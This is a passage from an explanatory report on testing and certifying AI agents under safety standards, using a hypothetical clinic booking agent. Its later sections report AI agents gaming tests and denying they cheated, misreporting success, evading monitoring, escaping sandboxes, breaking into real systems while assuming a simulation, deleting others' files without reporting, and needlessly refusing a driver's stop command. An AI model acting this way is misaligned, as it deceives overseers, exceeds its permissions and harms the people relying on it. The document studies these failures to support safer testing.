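IEC 61508 sets targets far below 1% for most safety functions. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has two scales. For a function that acts at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the target limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the target limits dangerous failures per hour. The last column below applies the rule of three to the least demanding hourly rate at each level.

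| Level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A 1% limit matches the edge of SIL 2 only for functions that act at most once a year. The booking agent does about 42 tasks an hour. If 1% of them failed dangerously, it would have 0.42 dangerous failures an hour, about 40,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1.

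Engineers demonstrate these figures for random hardware failures by taking the failure rates of individual parts from field data and combining them for the whole safety function. They have no such data for mistakes in new software, so the standard requires methods of specification, design, coding and testing that become stricter as the level rises. A SIL 3 certificate for software means that its developers followed the SIL 3 methods. It does not require anyone to have measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

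According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because measuring reliability isn't practical for every system, standards are unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

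### Why testing alone can't reach very low rates

Butler and Finelli made the classic argument about testing for rare failures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

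Engineers could also try to fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing would be enough. The booking agent partly fits this exception, because the company can run many sandboxes at once. If a run takes five minutes, 200 sandboxes could finish 30,000 runs in 12.5 hours. The company could therefore test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, although it would still need 30,000 realistic scenarios and a reliable way to grade them.

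In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from software reliability theory. They argue that builders of critical systems often set requirements near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. A system might meet such a requirement even though no one could show that it does before it goes into use.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to do this. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't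 provide enough evidence of safety before cars go on sale.

Some of the missing evidence has since come from cars in service. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, compares crash rates using mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. Using the booking agent would also produce evidence quickly, since it does 30,000 tasks a month, but patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

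### Getting more from fewer tests

A company usually knows something about a system before testing it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a limited claim by an expert and assumes the worst about everything the claim doesn't cover.

Suppose an expert has studied the booking agent's design and is 90% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the agent always fails, so the chance of failure on the next task is about 10%. After 300 clean tests, an agent that always fails is ruled out. The worst case is now that the initial 10% was the probability of an agent that fails about once in 280 tasks, and the chance of failure on the next task falls to about 1 in 4,300.

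An expert who was only 50% confident would get about 1 in 1,000 from the same tests. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from evidence such as a hazard analysis or a review of the guards. A researcher who reanalyzed the problem of self-driving cars argues similarly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence but strong claims remain hard to prove.

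Teams can also test the dangerous situations more often than they arise in practice. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum over situations:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of tasks in which a situation arises, and the p with the same subscript is the agent's failure rate in that situation. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is a clean-up involving recurring dialysis sessions. Thirty tests of that situation without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate, so it adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Random sampling would need about 30,000 tests to include 30 such cases. This reduction in testing depends on the hazard analysis, because it applies only to situations that somebody has identified and whose frequency the company knows.

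Kaur adds that a hard test is useful only if safe and unsafe agents respond differently. In an illustrative calculation, an unsafe agent fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails 10% of the time. One pass then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. If both agents fail the test 90% of the time, the result doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

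Engineers can also count near-failures, which are more common than disasters. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, responded to the RAND study by suggesting counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, and about a million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates.

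For the booking agent, the equivalent would be a deletion command that a guard refuses. At PocketOS, it might have been an agent using a credential from a file unrelated to its task. Such events are useful only if the company knows how often they would lead to harm, and that rate can change when the agent does. A new version might attempt fewer bad deletions but be better at getting around the guard.

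The calculation also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent and a database guard each pass 300 tests, and patients lose appointments only if both fail. If they fail independently, multiplying the two 1% limits gives 0.01%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more cautious bound from 2020 that doesn't assume independence. It adds the two sets of tests together, which gives 3/600, or 0.5%. Assuming independence therefore makes the limit 50 times lower, and the company would need to justify that assumption, for example by showing that the agent can't change the guard's settings.

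Many agents don't need very low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Such levels are enough when mistakes are easy to correct. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without a person checking the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests more runs where mistakes are serious. It also suggests that teams set minimum results before testing starts, so that they can't choose a threshold to suit the outcome.

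The booking company could set a different target for each kind of failure. If it tolerates clumsy messages in 1% of tasks, 300 clean tests are enough. If it tolerates a double booking in 1 task in 1,000, it needs 3,000. Even one deletion a year that leaves a patient without treatment is too many, and 1.1 million clean tests would show only that the rate is probably below one a year. The company would do better to make the database block such deletions, then test the block and look for ways around it.

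## Can the tests and the automated grader be relied on?

Passing 300 scenarios is good evidence about the booking agent only if the grader detects failures and the sandbox resembles live use. Like the grader, any program that car makers use to build or test a car's software can make mistakes. A compiler can turn correct code into faulty code, and a test tool can report a pass when a test has failed. ISO 26262 therefore has a procedure for deciding which tools engineers must qualify, meaning check and document, before relying on them.

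### Tool qualification in cars

Engineers first rate a tool's impact. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, describes this as whether the tool can introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. A tool that can do neither is in class TI1, and any other tool is in TI2. Engineers then rate error detection, which is their confidence that something else in their process would prevent or catch the tool's error. The chip maker Analog Devices summarizes the ratings as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for all other cases.

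Together the two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to Siemens, tools at TCL1 need no qualification, while those at TCL2 and TCL3 do. TCL3, the highest level, is for the tools that engineers trust least. A poor tool can be at TCL1 if engineers verify everything it produces, and Validas warns them not to rely on the correctness of a TCL1 tool.

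itemis, a software company, lists four ways to qualify a tool. Engineers can point to a record of successful use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or use one that its supplier developed under a safety standard. The choice depends on the TCL and the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool, the standard favors the first two methods at ASIL A and B, and the other two at ASIL C and D.

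The FDA has a similar rule for software that device makers use in production and quality management. Its current guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), explicitly includes AI tools. It defines a software function as "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. A typical example is software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable.

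The guidance illustrates this with two nearly identical systems that order and deliver manufacturing materials. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mix-up shouldn't compromise safety and the process risk isn't high. The second system does the checking itself, which makes it high risk, and the manufacturer must match its assurance work to the harm the device could cause. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover the software inside a device, so it is only an analogy for the booking company.

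### Which class a model grader belongs in

The booking agent's grader can fail to detect an error, so it is classed as TI2. If the pipeline ships every version that the grader passes, nothing else would catch a missed error before release, so the grader is classed as TD3 and therefore TCL3. Under the FDA's scheme, it would be high risk for the same reason.

A second check can change the grader's class, but only for the failures that check covers. A fixed rule that counts appointments before and after each task would catch most deletions the grader missed, so the team could argue for TD1 for deletions. The rule doesn't check whether the agent told a clinic the truth about what it had done, so the grader stays at TCL3 when it is used to judge those statements.

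Adding a second language model as a grader helps less, because both models may miss the same things. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes classifying all the AI tools in a car maker's toolchain and checking their output with conventional methods, such as automatic code analysis.

The booking company can realistically use only validation out of the four ways to qualify a tool. It rents the grader's model, so it can't examine how the provider developed the model, and the provider didn't follow a safety standard. A record of successful use would be weak evidence after the next model update.

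### How often graders are wrong

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) ran the test closest to the booking agent's situation. The agents looked up lab results and placed orders in a simulated system of patient records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one planted error of one of eight kinds. Six language models with downloadable weights then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

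The table gives the share of faulty runs caught when the judges saw the full trace. The checker is a set of fixed rules with access to the patient records.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by the average judge | Caught by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |
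| Action reported as done but never carried out | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Order decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| All eight kinds | 416 | 84% | 71% |

The average judge missed 16% of the errors. The fourth row is especially worrying for the booking agent, because a clinic that receives a false confirmation has no reason to check its calendar.

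The judges needed to see what the tools returned. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they couldn't tell correct runs from faulty ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning to the trace didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at catching misreported values. In a sample of 40 runs they had called safe, the judges noted in nine explanations that a value contradicted the record.

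Using six judges together was only slightly better than using the best one, because they mostly made the same mistakes. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding the checker raised this to 97%. The 97% figure may be optimistic for live use, because the same researcher designed both the errors and the checker.

Only 12 of the planted errors were in the highest severity class. Five of the six judges caught all 12, but by the formula for clean runs, a judge with that result could still miss up to 22% of such errors. The sixth, MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine, missed four tenfold overdoses.

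False alarms matter too. Among the six judges, gpt-oss 120B missed 4% of the errors but flagged 14% of the correct runs, while gpt-oss 20B missed 29% and flagged 1%. If a grader wrongly reports a serious finding in 1% of runs, and these mistakes are independent, a severity gate will block a faultless agent in 95% of 300-run tests (1 − 0.99^300). The team will then want to make the grader more lenient, which usually makes it miss more errors.

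Other studies used stronger judges but mostly report how often the judges agreed with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict in 269 of 300 everyday interactions, or 89.7%, though these didn't involve agents with tools. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labeled each of 160 agent traces as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 128, and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 109 of those, or 85.2%.

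An agreement rate doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed two of 177 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. A gate using it would seldom let an unsafe response through but would block many good versions. Graders also do well on obvious violations. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a model judge highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating in programming tasks.

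Even a good grader can't stop a faulty release if the gate doesn't use its scores. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders over several messages, in *Catching One in Five*. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate reported no failures. In a later set of 220, the automated grader flagged a suspected bug in 125, and the gate again passed everything. The gate was programmed to fail only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and didn't use the grader's scores.

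The judge also had no suitable category for order errors. It could score only whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its replies, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts under brand tone. In one test conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The results come from one company, and the test conversations deliberately included many hard cases, so the miss rate may be lower elsewhere. But any team can make the same wiring mistake, and planting a known failure in the pipeline would reveal it.

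### A qualification plan for the grader

Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* lists what engineers must specify before they qualify a tool under ISO 26262: the tool, its configuration, its use, the environment it runs in, the highest ASIL involved and the qualification methods. For the booking company's grader, the qualification plan would specify the exact model version, the prompt and criteria, the parts of the trace it receives, the failures it must catch and the worst harm a missed failure could cause.

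The company then needs traces with known verdicts. Past incidents would provide a few, and the rest can come from Ghafouri's method of planting one error in a correct run. At least two people should label the unclear cases independently, since in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* people disagreed on one trace in five.

The plan should set a separate limit on the grader's miss rate for each severity level, because a good average can hide misses of the worst failures. The limits below are invented. The last column gives the number of known violations the grader must catch, with no misses, to show at 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

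| Failure | Highest tolerable miss rate | Known violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments lost | 1% | 299 |
| False confirmation sent to a clinic | 5% | 59 |
| Clumsy message | 20% | 14 |

Maiorano's 60-case calibration included only 20 failures, too few for even the second row. The company also needs correct runs to measure false alarms, and it should withhold some cases from whoever tunes the grader's prompt. It then uses the measured miss rate in the formula that corrects the limit on the agent's failure rate.

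The company has to repeat the whole exercise when the grader gets a new model, prompt or set of criteria, or when the agent gets a new tool that lets it fail in new ways. If the provider can change the grader model without notice, the company can add the labeled cases to its nightly run. The cases only need to be graded again, so the agent doesn't have to repeat any tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did part of this in a study of cheating. AISI reports that its researchers revised their model-based monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on cases that people had identified by hand. They treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

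A team can sometimes avoid the problem by designing the test differently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses ordinary code to detect whether the agent takes them, so no model has to judge the result. The booking company could leave a decoy cloud key in the sandbox and fail any run that uses it. This check wouldn't have found PocketOS's token, but it would test whether the agent uses keys it comes across.

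### Agents that cheat on tests

Even if a grader applies its criteria perfectly, an agent may satisfy them without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks by finding information they wouldn't have in the situation the test was meant to imitate.

AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated at least once, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. A release gate therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of whether it cheated.

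In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of such behavior. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

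| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of this behavior would also be harmful in live use. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario where an agent had to free space in a shared cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The booking agent could make room on a full server in the same way. The cheating rates depend on how many tempting shortcuts the scenarios contain, so they are more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how often the booking agent would cheat.

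Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The booking company should therefore deny its agent access to old test traces, including the failed ones.

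Similar behavior occurs in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research lab Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

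### When an agent misjudges whether it is in a test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in live use, which would make the gate's result too favorable. A sandbox gives many clues that it is a test, such as a few hundred patients with invented names or a database that responds instantly. OpenAI found in one experiment that a model's honesty in evaluations depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

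*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July and called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that view in September. When researchers replayed the run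 and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but carried on in most replays.

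Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within the rules. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

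One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. This gives the booking company a reason to have one grader judge the actions and tool results without the agent's explanations. The company also has reason to recheck the grader when the agent's model changes, since a new model's explanations may be more likely to mislead it.

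These hacking tests ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But the agent at PocketOS also guessed wrongly that its deletion would affect only a test environment. The booking company can test for this weakness by running the same scenarios in an obviously artificial sandbox and a realistic one. If the agent is more careful in one than the other, the gate's result depends on whether the agent takes its environment to be real.

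A sandbox also needs a safety check. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. Before each run, the booking company's pipeline could try to reach the internet and the production database from inside the sandbox, and cancel the run if either attempt succeeds.

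### Failures after a passed test

Surveys give a rough idea of how often agents that pass testing fail in practice. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 readers and panel members about their organizations. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 61% of those running evaluations before release had seen at least one customer-facing failure in the previous 12 months caused by an agent or AI feature that had passed internal testing.

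The survey shows that passing a test often didn't prevent failures that customers noticed, but the figure isn't the failure rate of a typical release. A company that ships 50 versions a year, each with a 2% chance of a visible failure, has a 64% chance of at least one that year (1 − 0.98^50). The survey also doesn't count the failures that the tests prevented.

Companies also seem less willing to release changes on test results alone. Among respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents, 56% said their organizations already allowed some production changes based on automated results without human review or were working toward it within a year, down from 75% in July. The 56% includes the 32% whose organizations already allowed it, for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

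The fall may partly reflect who answered the survey. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and all of them chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Among the decision-makers who used autonomous agents, the share still fell from 88% to 61%, so the change in mix doesn't explain the whole drop. The survey can't establish the cause, or whether companies in general have become more cautious.

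The booking company can use each live failure to check its grader and tests. It can start by giving the live trace to the grader. If the grader passes it, the grader needs requalifying. If the grader flags it, the test suite probably lacked the scenario, and the team can try to reproduce the failure in the sandbox. If the agent never fails there even after many runs, the sandbox probably differs from live use in some way that matters.

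## Can a language model be certified under today's safety standards?

With better scenarios and a better grader, the booking company would learn more about how its agent behaves. A certifier would also want evidence of how developers specified, designed and checked the software, and much of that evidence doesn't exist for a language model. Today's standards therefore give a certifier little basis for accepting a language model as a safety function. A product that contains a language model may still be certified if something simpler keeps the product safe.

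### What the standards expect of software

Under Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, developers first write down what the software must do to keep the system safe. They then turn each requirement into a design, then code, then tests. They record the links between these steps so that a reviewer can trace a requirement forward to its test or a piece of code back to the requirement behind it. People read the code, tools analyze it without running it, and tests exercise more of its structure as the integrity level rises. ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 differ in detail but follow the same pattern.

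Take the rule that the database must refuse to delete a patient record with future appointments. In ordinary code this might take five lines. A reviewer can see that the code counts the future appointments and refuses unless the count is zero, and can ask what happens if the count itself fails. The company could instead put the rule in the agent's prompt, with these results:

| What the standards expect | The rule in ordinary code | The rule as a sentence in the prompt |
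|---|---|---|
| Written specification | States when the code must refuse, and developers build the code from it | The team can write the same sentence, but the provider didn't build the model from it |
| Traceable requirements | The requirement links to the lines that carry it out and to their tests | The requirement links to the sentence and to tests, but nobody can point to the part of the model that carries it out |
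| Inspectable code | A reviewer reads five lines | The behavior depends on billions of numbers that no reviewer can read as instructions |
| Structural test coverage | Two tests cover both outcomes of the decision | One harmless task runs almost the whole program |

The last row, on code coverage, is the oddest. The program that runs a language model is fairly short. It multiplies numbers representing the text by the model's weights, which are numbers set in training, and performs much the same operations whatever the text is about. A single request to move one appointment would therefore execute nearly every statement, and the team could report almost full coverage. That figure would give no information about the decisions that matter, such as whether a repeated dialysis session is a duplicate, because those decisions aren't branches in the program.

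A specification is also hard to supply because a request such as "sort out Thursday" has many acceptable outcomes and no complete list of them. The company can still list outcomes it will never accept.

The model's developer holds some of the missing evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) separates "upstream" problems, which arise when a laboratory develops a general-purpose model, from "downstream" problems, which arise when somebody builds it into a particular product. A car maker could once require a supplier of machine-learning software to document its choices from data collection to testing, but a car maker that pays to use a general-purpose model has no say in those choices and seldom sees a record of them.

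IEC 61508 also lets makers reuse software not developed to the standard, based on a later assessment or a record of use. The assessment would need most of the missing documents. A record of use looks more promising, because 12,500 copies of a popular model would together run for 300,000 hours in a day, the failure-free time that the rule of three requires for SIL 1. But those hours count only under the same conditions as clean tests do, and a record of drafting emails is poor evidence of how a model handles appointments.

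### How the standards treat AI

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 includes AI in its table of design techniques. The entry concerns "fault correction", meaning AI that responds to faults while the system is running, and it dates from long before language models. The table marks the technique as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it for SIL 1. A developer may still use the technique after justifying the choice, but the entry doesn't explain how to justify it.

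The draft third edition adds technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II technology, but developers can identify other methods to fill the gaps. Class III technology has no known set of sufficient methods.

The report also grades AI by its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from the booking service |
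|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety-related system and can make its decisions | A model decides whether to allow a deletion |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the deletion filter is faulty |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the safety-related system | A model helps write the filter's code |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent sends deletion commands that the filter must block |
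| D | Stands outside the safety function and can't affect it | A model writes the company's newsletter on a separate system |

A language model that decided which deletions to allow would be at level A1 and, on present evidence, probably in class III. One might argue for class II if the model answered one narrow question and the company could test it very heavily. At level C, the company has to show that the filter can handle whatever the agent sends, which is much easier.

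ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety and AI systems, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing it into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The specification was still a draft in 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document ISO publishes before a full standard is ready. It calls for "value alignment", defined as behavior that matches human values and what people expect of the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that only a few short sections cover value alignment, although many AI researchers consider it essential to safety.

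The specification suggests five methods. A company that rents its model from a provider can use three of them, namely adversarial testing, robustness testing and adopting an ethical framework. The fourth, "value specification", would in practice mean a prompt that tells the model how to behave, so it depends on the model following the prompt. The fifth, reward modelling, means training the model further on human judgments, which usually only the provider can afford to do.

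### Language models that take driving commands

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, set out what a car maker would have to show before letting a language model turn spoken commands into driving actions. They start their safety argument with a claim about the whole vehicle, then consider two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. The model may do something other than what the driver wants, or it may respond too late.

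For the first cause, the car maker would need evidence that it chose a suitable model, evaluated it in the vehicle and added guardrails. For the second, it would need suitable computing hardware, a fast enough model and continued testing. The researchers found the argument incomplete for both causes. For example, they couldn't say how a safety monitor would recognize a misaligned command.

They then tried an open-source system called Talk2Drive. One program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model picks a script, and the script controls the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands for each of four models, ten each for highway driving, intersections and parking:

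| Model | Agreed with a simple keyword rule | Mean response time | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 86 metres in 3.1 seconds and nearly three kilometres in 105. Newer models have replaced all four, and faster hardware or a setting that makes a model reason less would change the times. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, but their evidence is thin, since only one such model completed the test and they gave up on another. Whichever model is used, a car needs a guaranteed maximum response time, which an average can't supply.

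The agreement figures are weak evidence of safety. The keyword rule responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, so a different response may be better, and the researchers don't treat the rule's responses as the correct answers. The models also didn't receive identical input, because the researchers spoke every command again for each model and the transcripts differed.

Two individual cases are more informative. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo was told "Stop here please" and replied that it couldn't assist with that request. A needless refusal is a nuisance in a chatbot, but in this setting it means the car doesn't stop. In the second, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the transcription came back empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a change to the left lane. An ordinary line of code that ignores empty transcripts would have prevented the second failure, but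 no such line would have fixed the first.

ISO/PAS 8800 names methods for value alignment but doesn't give enough detail to complete the safety argument. ISO 21448 already covers slow responses, but the models responded too slowly to support the argument. Feakins and colleagues also raise a problem that no existing standard addresses, which is how engineers should deal with a model whose interpretation of the road may not carry over from one moment to the next.

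### The FDA's discussion paper

American regulators are at an earlier stage. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

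*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) classifies risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output. It lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. A score for the risk of a future heart attack is at the first level, and telling a patient to go to the emergency room is at the second.

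Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, since less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to hurt somebody. The first axis also resembles the controllability scale for cars.

According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA reasons that software of this kind accepts too many inputs and produces too many outputs for anyone to test them all. The agency is therefore considering a two-part "competency-based" assessment, modelled on the way doctors qualify. One part, benchmarking, would test clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behavior, communication and how well the device copes with new situations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For agents, it could also test whether they plan and carry out multi-step tasks safely.

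The second part, clinical confirmation, would check the device against real practice. The maker might run it on past patients' data, have clinicians judge its answers or conduct a study with new patients. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs on live cases alongside the clinic's staff, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care.

Lenz considers this much the same as the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her stronger criticism is that the paper never explains how a maker should write the design requirements for such a device. Acceptance criteria have to come from those requirements, so the question arguably comes before any discussion of benchmarks. The same missing specification is an obstacle to certification under IEC 61508. An exam doesn't replace it, because somebody must still decide what counts as a pass.

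The paper also addresses the device maker's limited information about a model it rents. The maker would have to evaluate the finished device, but the model's provider could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA's device center has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

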